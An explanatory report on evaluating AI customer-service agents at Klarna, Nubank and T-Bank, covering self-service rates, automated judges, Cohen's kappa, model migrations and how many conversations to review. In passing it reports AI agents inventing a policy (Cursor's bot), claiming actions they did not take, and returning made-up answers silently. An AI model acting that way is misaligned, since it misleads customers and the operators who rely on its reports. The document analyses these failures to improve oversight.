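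To provide these people, Klarna began a pilot that Siemiatkowski compared to Uber, in which agents would choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. When the pilot was announced, it had two agents, both freelancers. Ivanova gives the starting pay as 400 kronor (about $41), presumably an hour. Klarna's spokesperson, Clare Nordstrom, told CX Dive that the company was looking for students, professionals and entrepreneurs who would answer customers and also report back on the product. Siemiatkowski hoped eventually to replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna used through outsourcing firms, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. So thousands of people were still answering Klarna's customers more than a year after the announcement about 700 agents.

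CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* raised a reasonable doubt about the plan. Casual work suits simple questions, but the AI now handles most of those, and the remaining cases need more training and experience. An agent who logs in for three hours on a Sunday may have to handle a disputed debt, a suspected fraud and a customer who has already argued with the bot.

### Layoffs, rehiring and the number 700

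The record supports little of the popular story that Klarna fired 700 people, replaced them with a chatbot and hired them back when the chatbot failed.

Klarna never announced that it had dismissed 700 support agents because of the assistant, but Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* says the company "effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot". An earlier layoff probably adds to the confusion. In May 2022, Klarna laid off about 10% of its 7,000 employees, or about 700 people, as Silicon Canals noted. That was 21 months before it announced the assistant and half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

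CX Dive wrote in 2025 that Klarna had laid off workers when it committed fully to AI. Siemiatkowski disputed this in a February 2026 podcast interview, which CX Dive also covered. He said Klarna had used fewer outsourced agents and their employers had moved them to other clients, so "nobody lost their job". His claim is about what happened at other companies, and nobody seems to have checked it.

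Klarna's own workforce shrank, but much of the decline had other causes or began earlier. The company stopped hiring around the end of 2023, before it announced the assistant. A year later its headcount was down 22% to 3,500, mostly because it didn't replace people who left, according to Bloomberg's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024). CX Dive credits AI with the whole decline from 7,000 to 3,000, but that decline includes the layoffs of 2022.

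Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* described the company as "inviting humans to return", but Nordstrom spoke of recruits for a new kind of role and did not mention former staff. Tech.co also put the AI's share of chats at 75%, while the original press release, copied in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, gives two thirds. Klarna has deleted its own copy of the release, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*.

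### The assistant and the staff since then

Klarna kept the assistant throughout. In May 2025 Nordstrom said it still handled two thirds of inquiries. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reported that, after the headlines about the assistant's failure, Siemiatkowski insisted Klarna was giving AI more customer service work. By November the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, and again called customer satisfaction "on-par" with that of human agents. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, signed by the board in February 2026, adds that Klarna expanded the assistant during the year and that it also answers questions about products, prices and deliveries.

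The most favourable reading for Klarna is that its AI worked and the company repaired the human side of its customer service. Many customers only want to know whether they have paid, and even Leggett, who called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment", considers such questions a perfect candidate for automation. It is sensible to let software answer them and spend more on the people who handle the rest. The evidence fits this reading, but it doesn't show that the AI got better at difficult cases. The AI's workload grew by 22% between the two announcements, while Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the year to September 2025 alone, so more customers asking the same simple questions could explain all of the increase in workload.

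The savings are also hard to verify. Klarna spent $287 million on customer service and operations in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024, according to Fintech Takes, which took the figures from the company's filing for its share sale. The larger drop, in 2023, came before the assistant launched. In the third quarter of 2025 these costs rose to $50 million, from $42 million a year earlier. That doesn't refute the claimed saving, because the number of users grew faster than costs and the cost per active user fell by roughly 10%. Klarna presumably compares its spending with what it would have paid without the AI, a sum that outsiders can't check.

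Klarna now recruits customers to work part-time from home as human agents, alongside the contractors it still uses. Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that satisfaction with these agents was "through the roof", but gave no number. He described human contact both as a "VIP experience" and as something for everyone who wants it, and these aims may conflict. Klarna's paid memberships include premium customer support, so it could technically keep both promises even if paying members waited two minutes for a person and everyone else waited forty.

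Figures on the assistant have become scarcer since then. In November 2026 Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active consumers, but its list of highlights for the quarter had no measure of customer service. On the same day it opened a waiting list for a "Klarna AI-assistant" on WhatsApp and iMessage. Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) presents this as a personal assistant for shopping and errands. Despite its name, it is a different product from the support assistant, and their numbers won't be comparable.

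### Two systems with the same self-service rate

You can learn little from the share of chats an AI closes. Suppose, for example, that the household shop tests two AI agents on 1,000 requests each. Each closes 700 without a person, which gives both a self-service rate of 70%.

| What happened in the 700 closed chats | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent solved the problem | 640 | 420 |
| It did not, and the customer wrote again within a week | 20 | 90 |
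| It did not, and the customer complained by another route | 5 | 20 |
| It did not, and the customer gave up | 35 | 170 |

Agent B failed 280 customers and Agent A failed 60. The chat software's records cannot show this difference, because customers who give up close the window just as those who got an answer do. B may even look cheaper, because customers who give up add no service costs, though the shop loses money if they stop buying. The shop could also raise B's rate to 80% by hiding the button for reaching a person. Mitchell describes the general problem that service gets worse when service teams make a target of "containment" or "deflection", the trade's terms for keeping customers away from staff.

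The shop already counts repeat contact, which researchers also tracked in a field experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. About 3% of A's closed chats lead to another message about the same problem, against 13% of B's. The shop has to link its channels to measure this accurately, or a customer who phones after a chat will count as a new request. A also receives fewer complaints than B, 5 against 20, but with such small numbers a shop could easily mistake a bad week for a bad agent. Complaints are useful mainly for what the customers write in them.

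Ratings are more misleading. If one in five customers with a solved problem leaves a rating, always a good one, and one in twenty of the others leaves a rating, always a bad one, then Agent A has 98% good ratings and Agent B has 86%. The shop might accept 86%, although B solved only 60% of the problems in the chats it closed. The response rates hint at the difference, because 19% of A's customers left a rating and only 14% of B's did. Klarna presented its satisfaction score without a response rate, and such a score can hide a large group of customers who left no rating.

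To find that group, the shop has to look at the chats where the customer never replied to the agent's last message. Suppose there are 300 of these for A and 400 for B. The counts alone don't show which agent failed more often, because many satisfied customers also leave without replying. But if an employee reads 50 of each agent's chats alongside the order records, they will find about 6 failures for A and 21 for B. They will also see what went wrong, for instance that B gave the same paragraph about returns three times to a customer asking about a missing parcel.

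The harm that Agent B does falls under what the policy of Klarna's bank calls "customer outcome risk", which includes operating services in ways that lead to poor results for customers. The policy makes the board ultimately responsible for managing this risk, but directors who see only the number of chats handled could not tell whether they had bought Agent A or Agent B.

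## Nubank: reading conversations before and during a gradual launch

Nubank, a Latin American digital bank with more than 100 million customers, has published more than Klarna about how its engineers test, launch and correct an AI agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) presents five agents and describes one in detail. That agent answers customers who have ordered a bank card and want to know where it is, one of the most common questions the bank receives.

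### The card-delivery agent

Nubank's support staff already followed written procedures. The engineers turned the one for missing cards into a routine, an ordered list of steps for the agent:

1. Greet the customer and establish what the problem is.
2. Look up the order and the tracking data.
3. Compare the delivery status with the expected dates.
4. Ask questions that suit the address, such as whether the building has a concierge.
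5. Offer a new card if the problem remains.

The agent has three tools. One fetches the customer's profile and address, one checks the order system for tracking and delivery dates, and one orders a replacement card. The bank requires every tool that acts on an account to be safe to call twice, because a model that gets no clear answer from a tool may call it again. Without this requirement, the customer could receive two cards.

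The system records every tool call with its inputs, outputs, duration and any error. If the agent writes "your new card is on its way", a reviewer can check whether it called the replacement tool and whether the call succeeded.

The model's prompt has separate parts for general instructions (on role, tone and legal limits), the routines, ready-made replies, tool descriptions, and notes on what the customer has already said. Each part has its own version number, so the team can change a routine without changing the rest, and can later see which versions the model used to answer a particular customer.

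The agent hands the conversation to a person when the case falls outside its routines, when it can't get the data it needs, or when it has low confidence in its reply. A failed lookup appears in the log, so the second condition is easy to check. The third is more doubtful, because Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they measure confidence, and Cursor's bot showed no sign of uncertainty when it stated its invented device rule. A later version of the card agent also recognised frustrated customers and transferred them early.

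### Starting with 1% of customers

The first version, V0, could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person. Ten later versions added the routine, account lookups, replacement cards and limits on reply length. Each started with 1% of the traffic, and the bank then raised its share. Nubank's general rule is to start a new version at 1 to 5% and watch the self-service rate, customer satisfaction, handovers and errors.

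Suppose 10,000 customers a day ask about their cards and a new version serves 1% of them, or 100 customers. If it gives a wrong date in one chat out of ten, it misleads about 10 customers a day instead of the 1,000 it would mislead at full launch. But a fault that affects one chat in a thousand will turn up only about once every ten days. A small launch therefore limits the harm from common faults but reveals little about rare ones, so staff have to keep reading conversations as the share grows.

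Surveys are too slow to guide such a launch. Nubank measures satisfaction with the transactional net promoter score, for which it asks customers right after a chat whether they would recommend the service. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, and ranges from −100 to 100. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a later live test in which the bank had 27,800 observations for the self-service rate but only 2,000 for satisfaction. At 1% of traffic, collecting that many answers would take a long time. Gupta and Braithwaite write on the bank's engineering blog that Nubank therefore uses an automated judge to score every conversation.

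### Masking customer data

Both the judge and the people who check it need real conversations, which at a bank contain addresses, balances and debts. Before using conversations in tests, Nubank runs them through a program that removes or masks names and other direct identifiers and blanks out sensitive financial details. Only staff with certain roles may open the logs and test sets. Their access expires, and the bank audits it. When Nubank sends masked text to an outside model, the contract forbids the supplier from training on that text.

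These measures make the conversations pseudonymous, which protects customers less than anonymity would. A customer who writes "I'm the only dentist on the island" is still recognisable after a program has removed her name.

Masking can also remove evidence that a reviewer needs. One of Nubank's tests checks whether the agent collected a complete address. If a black bar covers the whole address, the reviewer can't tell whether the postcode was missing. Replacing the address with "[street] [number] [city]" hides the details but shows that there was no postcode. Gupta and colleagues don't describe their masks in this detail, but any operator that reviews conversations has to decide what each mask leaves visible. The household shop, for example, could replace a customer's name with a code, keep the dates and refund amounts, and let only the quality lead identify the customer when the shop owes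 them money.

### From conversations to an automated judge

Nubank uses five yes-or-no tests to judge whether a chat went well. They cover card replacement errors, address collection, the use of delivery data, reply length and whether the agent resolved the case. Three analysts from the bank's operations staff label each conversation and write down their reasons, and the majority decides.

Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, passes on advice from the consultant Hamel Husain, who also wants yes-or-no labels with written reasons but prefers a single expert, because one person applies one standard. This costs less and would suit the household shop. But the judge will then miss problems that person misses, whereas disagreement among three analysts shows that a question is vague. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often their analysts disagreed, so a judge that matches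 the majority in 73% of chats may be poor, or the analysts may have been split on many of the other chats.

The engineers' first judge for the address test had about 12 lines of instructions. It marked down chats in which the customer only wanted tracking information and nobody needed an address. It also failed the agent when a customer had confirmed the address on file, because the agent had not asked for the street and city again.

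An optimisation program called GEPA then rewrote the judge's instructions in about 500 rounds. The judge, running on the small model GPT-4.1-mini, scored labelled chats. A stronger model, GPT-5.1, used the judge's mistakes and the analysts' reasons to propose new wording, and GEPA kept the versions that did better. The engineers used 70% of the labelled chats for this tuning and held back the other 30% for the final test, since a judge can do well on examples it was tuned on and badly on new ones.

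The tuned instructions are about 80 lines long. The judge now has to work out whether the customer needs a replacement, whether a physical card will be sent and whether it is going to the address on file. It then checks whether the agent asked for every part of the address, but only if the address is new.

| Test | Labelled chats | Always guessing the commoner answer | Hand-written judge | Tuned judge |
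|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card replacement | 888 | 51.11% | 77.78% | 82.00% |
| Address collection | 90 | 77.78% | 68.88% | 88.89% |
| Use of delivery data | 816 | 56.62% | 58.07% | 73.01% |
| Length of replies | 246 | 51.11% | 74.00% | 76.89% |

The percentages are how often each judge matched the analysts on the held-back chats. Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the fifth test, on resolving the case.

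On address collection, the hand-written judge did worse than a rule that gives the same answer every time. An operator who saw only the judge's 68.88% might have thought it mediocre but usable. The tuned judge did better, but on only 27 chats (30% of 90). It matched the analysts on 24 of them and the constant guess matched on 21, a difference of three conversations. Gupta and colleagues give the tuned judge a margin of error of zero, but that margin comes from five repeated runs and doesn't measure how the judge would do on other chats.

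If failures were the rarer answer in this test, a judge that passed every chat would be 77.78% accurate without finding a single failure. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, recommends separately measuring the share of real failures that the judge flags and the share of good conversations that it passes. Nubank's results don't separate these two rates. Even a judge that does well on both can miss failures such as false successes if it reads only the chat.

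### Cohen's kappa

Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of conversations on which the two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance.

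Suppose two judges each score the same 100 chats:

| | Judge B: failed | Judge B: passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: failed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge A: passed | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Each judge flags 20 of the 100 chats as failed, but they agree on only 10 of these failures. They also agree on 70 passes, so they agree on 80% of the chats (pₒ = 0.80). By chance, both would say "failed" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 of the chats and "passed" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

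If judge B passed all 100 chats, the two would still agree on 80. But chance agreement would also be 0.80, so kappa would be 0. At Nubank, GPT-4.1-mini gave every chat the same label when it used the hand-written instructions for the card-replacement test, and its kappa with the larger GPT-4.1 was 0.00. That is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of 77.78% in the table, because a constant answer should score about 51% on that test. The two results may come from different sets of chats, but Gupta and colleagues don't explain the difference.

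After tuning, the kappa between the same two models rose to 0.745. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o reached 0.895, and GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. Gupta and colleagues mention 0.8 as a level that inspires confidence, so the small model used as the judge falls slightly short.

All of these figures compare one model with another. Seven models that follow the same 80 lines can agree because the lines are clear or because they make the same mistake. An operator needs to know how well the judge agrees with people. On the card-replacement test, where the labels were almost evenly split, an accuracy of 82% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.64 between the judge and the analysts' majority. That is clearly better than chance but well below 0.950.

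### The fast loop and the slow loop

Nubank's engineers can use tuned judges to test a change before any customer sees it, a process they call the fast loop. When a judge flags a failure, they look for the part of the text or the tool that caused it, fix it and score the new version on real or simulated conversations. The new version can go live if it does at least as well as the current one.

Gupta and Braithwaite report that the card-delivery agent at first had to call three tools in sequence: check the card's status, verify the address, then order a replacement. It frequently got the sequence wrong or stopped partway. If a customer has just moved, a replacement ordered before the address check goes to the old address. The chat might look perfect, with a polite apology and a promise of a new card, while the log shows the calls in the wrong sequence.

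The engineers removed the fault by writing a single tool that carries out all three steps in a fixed order, so the model only decides whether the delivery needs fixing. Gupta and Braithwaite say that the team had been "idiots" to make a language model do the work of a script. (Gupta and colleagues still list three separate tools, so the two accounts may describe different versions.)

The slow loop starts from live results, which can show patterns that offline tests may miss. For example, one group of customers may be less satisfied than the rest, or handovers may rise after the bank launches a new product. Fixing these problems usually takes a larger change, such as a new routine or a redesigned tool.

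### Changing the model from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5

When Nubank tried the card-delivery agent on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1, the agent stopped looking up customer data before it answered. GPT-4.1 had inferred that a question about a delivery requires the customer's records. This requirement wasn't in the instructions, and GPT-5 followed them more literally. More generally, Gupta and Braithwaite say newer models "assume a lot less".

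The engineers added one rule requiring a tool call before any reply that depends on customer data. The agent then resumed looking things up. The GPT-5 version failed less often than its predecessor on every test except reply length, because it wrote longer answers. Its live results were also better.

A model change like this one needs an owner, who holds it back until the tests pass and decides which trade-offs to accept. At Nubank, somebody had to judge whether better checking was worth longer replies, because a test can't determine that. The change also needs a full retest. If the engineers had repeated only the test for the missing lookups, they would not have noticed the longer replies. Nubank runs its whole set of tests before it changes a model and keeps separate baseline results for each model.

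Other research supports this caution. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared commercial models with their successors on several benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, the newer model did reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others, even where the overall score suggested otherwise.

Nubank met the same problem later, when it considered replacing GPT-5.2 in its card-management agent with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own computers. In simulated chats, Qwen3.5 left fewer conversations incomplete, but it failed the test on retrieving information in 35.2% of them, against 2.4% for GPT-5.2. The average failure rate over the four tests was 20.9% for Qwen3.5 and 17.2% for GPT-5.2, so an engineer who saw only the averages would have missed how much worse retrieval had become. Alcobaça and colleagues report that the team reduced these failures by revising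 the instructions, but they don't say by how much. In the live test that followed, the self-service rate rose by 8.82 percentage points and satisfaction did not change detectably.

An operator can't avoid such changes by staying with a model it likes, because suppliers withdraw old models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source applications handled model withdrawals. It found silent failures in 14 of 180 genuine migrations, where the software returned an apology, an empty result or a made-up answer instead of reporting the error. For example, one application that identified breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

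Where the supplier allows it, an operator can at least choose when to update the model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed and running the tests after every update, however small. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also recommends rerunning them after changes to the instructions or major updates to the documents the system consults.

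The judge also runs on a model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Qwen 3.0 got wrong 22.6% of the judgments that Qwen 2.5 had got right. If an operator changes its agent and its judge in the same week, it can't tell which one changed the scores. It should change one at a time and compare a new judge with the human labels before relying on it.

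### Results for the five agents

Nubank used the same method for four more agents and compared each with an earlier system in live tests:

| Agent | Satisfaction compared with human staff | Change in self-service rate | Change in satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +4.8 | +38.3 |
| Product explanation | −6.2 | −1.5 | +12.3 |
| Credit limit | −7.1 | +7.5 | +4.5 |
| Card delivery | −10 | +29 | +37 |
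| Debt management | −23.6 | +2.9 | +40 |

All figures are in points. Satisfaction rose for every agent, and the self-service rate rose for four of them. The self-service rate fell for the product-explanation agent, and Gupta and colleagues attribute this to temporary failures of requests to the language model.

Both measures usually rose together, which is good evidence of improvement because an operator can easily raise one at the expense of the other. An agent that sends every difficult or angry customer to a person, for example, will get better ratings but a lower self-service rate. However, the size of the gains depends on the starting point. The card-delivery agent's 37-point gain is relative to V0, which couldn't look up an order, so most of it may come from giving the agent access to the data and a way to act on it.

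Customer satisfaction with the debt-management agent rose by 40 points, the largest gain of any agent, but it is still 23.6 points below satisfaction with human staff, by far the largest shortfall. The agent tells customers about overdue loans, works out instalment plans and guides them through the offers. The arithmetic takes several steps, and the customers may be frightened or ashamed. An operator that saw the gain but not the shortfall might send more debtors to this agent. Nubank says that its agents make no irrevocable decisions about credit or debt, and that customers can contest outcomes.

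The comparison with staff is rough because people and agents don't serve the same customers. Staff receive the cases an agent has handed over, which are probably harder, and customers who have just got past a bot may rate a person more generously. The figures for the two card agents are also hard to reconcile. In the live test that Alcobaça and colleagues report, the card-management agent scored 36.69 points above the card-delivery agent. If the card-delivery agent was 10 points below human staff, the newer card-management agent should have been well above them, but Nubank puts it 1.1 points below. The newer agent handles a wider range of requests, so the customers and the human benchmark may both have changed. Points from separate experiments also can't simply be added together.

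### How far the evidence goes

Nubank is reporting on itself, as Klarna did, and outsiders can't read the conversations. *Screen Before You Serve* has two authors who work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator the bank used. Nubank does publish more unfavorable results than Klarna does, including the shortfall in debt management and a judge that did worse than guessing.

Its central claim is that better scores from the judges before launch predict happier customers afterwards. The evidence comes from V0 to V10 of the card-delivery agent. The versions with the largest drop in failures, about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction, while V6 hardly improved either offline or live. But all eleven are versions of one agent, and the later ones build on the earlier ones. Two measures that both improve over a year of steady work will correlate even if neither predicts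 the other. The engineers also used the judges to drop unpromising versions before launch, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked any of them.

There is even less evidence that the simulated customers are reliable. Alcobaça and colleagues compared the judge's scores on simulated and real chats for four versions of the card-delivery agent and found a correlation of 0.74. With only four versions, unrelated scores would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. However, the same versions scored best and worst in both simulated and real chats.

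Simulated customers also write more than real ones. They typed a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, a quarter of whom sent only one message. An agent that does well when a customer explains everything may do badly when the customer writes only "card??". The simulator also generates the tools' responses itself, so it can't reveal faults in the bank's systems. It is useful for discarding bad versions with little effort, but staff still have to read what real customers write.

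Gupta and colleagues also claim that their corrections are "surgical", so that changing one step of a routine doesn't require testing the whole text. This is the weakest part of their method, because the model reads all the parts together, and a new sentence about addresses can affect how it answers a question about delivery dates. *DAAF* (2026), a study of how to repair agents, found that replacing one component changed the outcome in 11.36% of cases when it was the only change, and in 31.02% when there were other changes alongside it.

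*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed the logs of a coding agent that revises its own program after a failure. A typical revision repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6 others. Customer service differs from coding, and engineers who know their bank should do better than a program that edits itself. But in Nubank's own tests, unnecessary transfers to staff rose from 22.4% to 34.0% of simulated chats when the team revised the card-management agent's instructions by hand.

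The engineers found this before any customer used that version, because they had scored the whole conversation for needless transfers. The simulator produces 100 chats in under ten minutes and the judge scores them without staff, so skipping tests after a small correction saves little time or work.

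## A support agent under expert review: how many conversations to read

Reading real conversations takes staff time, so an operator has to decide how many to read and how to choose them. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a support agent and the trained assessors who read thousands of its conversations. The "operators" in the title are human support staff.

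The researchers, who work at T-Tech, don't name the bank that uses the agent. It is presumably T-Bank, because T-Technology Group's research website carries that bank's name and licence. T-Bank is a Russian bank without branches, formerly called Tinkoff, according to AK&M's *T-Bank launches Chinese-language support and ATMs* (2026).

The agent answers questions about a referral programme, which pays customers a bonus for inviting friends. Many customers ask why a bonus hasn't arrived. The agent's seven tools can look up the customer's referrals, the current offers and the programme's rules, but they can't pay a bonus or change a record. The agent hands the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one, rejects the agent's explanation or needs an action the agent can't take. It replaced a bot that followed a fixed tree of 20 scenarios.

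### Why staff replies are an unreliable model

Support staff can see records that such an agent can't, so the obvious training method, copying what staff wrote to earlier customers, can teach it to make claims it can't check. For example, if an employee looks up a payment and writes "your bonus will arrive on Thursday", the sentence is true, but a model that copies it learns to promise dates without seeing a payment record.

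To measure this problem, the researchers used Walker, a checking program that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It split 2,760 staff replies into 8,680 factual claims and looked for each one in the agent's documents and in the records its tools return. It found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had nothing unresolved. About half of the unsupported claims depended on missing or incomplete customer records, and the others on rules or procedures that weren't in the agent's documents. Staff mistakes seem to have played a small part, affecting at most about 5% of the examples the researchers inspected.

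They used the two kinds of claim differently. Unsupported claims showed them what to fix. For example, one employee had told a customer that a referral's status takes time to change. No document mentioned this delay, so an editor added that the status updates within 96 hours. About a third of the gaps Walker reported in a test of 100 examples were false alarms, so people check its findings before changing anything.

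Supported claims went into training. The model writes eight answers to the same customer, other language models score them, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. The core of the score is

p × (0.3 + 0.7c)

where p measures how well the evidence the agent looked up supports its answer, and c measures how much of the supported content of the staff reply the answer covers. A fully supported answer that covers half of that content scores 0.65. One that covers everything, but has support for only half of what it claims, scores 0.5.

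When the researchers rewarded coverage alone, an automated judge flagged 76.7% of the model's text answers for unsupported claims or broken rules, because the model wasn't penalised for adding facts. Rewarding support alone lowered this to 24.8%, but the model became evasive and more often missed what the customer needed. The final score, which also rewards looking up the right documents and penalises broken rules, lowered it to 8.6%.

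Stoianov and colleagues also tried a simpler correction. They removed the unsupported claims from staff replies and trained a model to copy the rest. That model addressed the customer's need in only 55.2% of cases, against 80.4% for a model trained on the filtered output of a stronger model. A reply about a late payment, for example, may still be true without the payment date but no longer help the customer.

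Staff decisions to accept or reject suggestions are also a noisy guide. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier T-Tech system that suggested actions to support staff. The researchers analysed 9,370 rejections and estimated that 37.2% reflected personal preferences or optional steps.

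### What counted as an error

The bank's own assessors, who had trained for the job and passed an exam on labelled examples, judged the new agent. They checked whether its replies and actions met the customer's need, and they could see the customer's records. A consultation error could be a needless question, a failure to respond to an upset customer, or any advice, question or action unrelated to the customer's need. The bank's rubric marks some errors as critical, and the agent had to keep these below 5% of the reviewed segments.

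For the live trials, the researchers drew conversations at random from each system over the same period, whatever their outcome. They mixed the conversations and didn't tell the assessors which system had produced each one. An error counted only if at least three of five assessors chose the same category. This rule excludes one person's odd judgment, but also any real error that only two assessors noticed.

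The main trial ran for eight days and randomly assigned customers to the old bot or the new agent, each of which handled more than 17,500 conversations. The assessors evaluated 747 interactions.

| Measure | Old bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with at least one consultation error | 25.9% | 9.3% |
| Action unrelated to the customer's need | 17.1% | 1.5% |
| Question unrelated to the need | 7.6% | 3.2% |
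| Advice unrelated to the need | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| Conversations closed without a person | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers in contact again within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction rating | 4.45 | 4.38 |

Most of the improvement came from the agent taking far fewer irrelevant actions than the old bot. Its advice was no better and may have been slightly worse, though that difference could be due to chance. An operator that relied on customer ratings would have missed the improvement, because there was no detectable change in satisfaction and customers rated only 8.8% of the new agent's conversations.

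The blinding was probably imperfect. Conversations with the old bot averaged 15 messages and those with the new agent 8, so an experienced assessor could often have guessed which was which. The company was also assessing its own product. Still, a fall from 25.9% to 9.3% is too large to be chance. In a separate check of 722 segments from the new agent, about five (0.7%) contained a critical error.

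### The review after launch

The assessors kept reading consultations after the agent entered regular use. Over the 19 of its first 25 days for which results were available, they recorded errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.07%. At five minutes each, reading all of these once, about 717 a day, would take about 60 hours of staff time a day, so few operators could do the same.

The agent's error rate was 9.3% in the trial and 12.07% after launch, but Stoianov and colleagues don't treat the two figures as directly comparable, because the mix of customer requests and the way conversations entered the review may have differed. In the trial, the agent and the old bot served similar customers in the same week, so a rush of difficult questions would have affected both. After launch, the old bot was no longer running for comparison. If the bank introduced a confusing new offer in October,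 the error rate could rise even if the agent was as good as before.

Chance may also explain part of the gap. The usual margin of error for a percentage, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of conversations with an error and n is the number of conversations read. If about half of the 747 interactions in the trial belonged to the new agent, its 9.3% has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. The true rate in the trial could then have been as high as 12.2%.

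For the review after launch, p is 0.1207 and n is 13,615, which gives a margin of 0.55 percentage points, or a range from 11.5% to 12.6%. This margin is correct only under several assumptions.

- The bank chose the consultations at random. The researchers describe random selection from each system in the trials, but a review after launch could have used other rules. Six of the 25 days are also missing from the count.
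- The errors are independent of one another. If a lookup tool breaks for an afternoon and 40 customers get the same wrong reply, the review records 40 errors with one cause. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formula suggests.
- The assessors are right. This can fail in surprising ways. When the researchers compared an automated judge with human labels on 1,025 other answers, they found that the labelling software had garbled currency symbols. People had marked errors because of this in 139 answers, though the agent had written the symbols correctly. They had also overlooked real omissions in 40 answers that the judge caught.

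Reading more conversations would reduce the margin of error but wouldn't correct a garbled display.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many conversations. At an error rate of 12%, reading 100 gives a margin of 6.4 percentage points, reading 400 gives 3.2 and reading 1,600 gives 1.6. If the household shop reads 400 conversations before a correction and 400 after it, and the error rate falls from 12% to 9%, it still can't be confident that the correction helped. It would do better to check whether the fault it corrected has disappeared.

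### The chance of meeting a failure

An operator needs far fewer conversations to discover a common fault than to measure it precisely. If a failure occurs in a share p of all conversations, a random conversation avoids it with probability 1 − p. All n conversations avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Random conversations read | Failure in 5% of chats | Failure in 1% | Failure in 0.1% |
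|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

The number of chats to read hardly depends on how many the company has. A shop with 5,000 chats a month needs to read about as many as a bank with 5 million, which is hard on small operators.

The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises every failure. If a tired reviewer notices only half of them, the chance of catching a 1% failure in 300 conversations drops from 95% to 78%. A reviewer who sees a failure only once may also dismiss it as a fluke, and the chance that a 1% failure appears at least twice in the 300 is about 80%.

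Sometimes a reviewer finds nothing wrong, just as surgeons sometimes have no complications to report for an operation so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a simple rule for such cases. If an event has not occurred in n cases, and n is above 30, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05, which gives a p of roughly 3/n.

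If the household shop reads 300 chats and finds no invented delivery dates, the agent could still be inventing them in up to 1% of chats. The shop would need to read 3,000 chats without finding one to bring that figure down to 0.1%. A looser standard takes much less reading to check. Sixty random conversations without a critical error would show, at the same confidence, that the rate of such errors is below the bank's limit of 5%.

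### Why to read in the first days

A fault in the workflow recurs until somebody corrects it, so the timing of a review matters as well as the number of conversations read. If the shop's agent has 1,000 chats a day and gives a false answer in 1% of them, it misleads 10 customers on the first day and 300 in a month.

Suppose the shop has time to read 300 conversations in the first month. If it reads 10 a day, it will find the fault on about the tenth day, on average, after roughly 100 customers have received the false answer. If it reads all 300 on the evening of the first day, it will very probably find the fault that night. Fixing it the next morning would spare nearly all of the other 290 customers from the false answer. Both plans take 25 hours at five minutes a conversation, but the second needs several people reading at once.

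Reading conversations early works best for frequent faults that are easy to repair. If a rare fault could injure someone, the shop has to block it beforehand instead of waiting to find it by reading.

Early customers may also differ from later ones. An operator that first offers its agent in the app, for example, will hear mostly from people who are comfortable with apps. They may write clearer questions than customers who arrive later by other routes. The first group's error rate is then a poor guide to the second's, however many conversations the operator reads.

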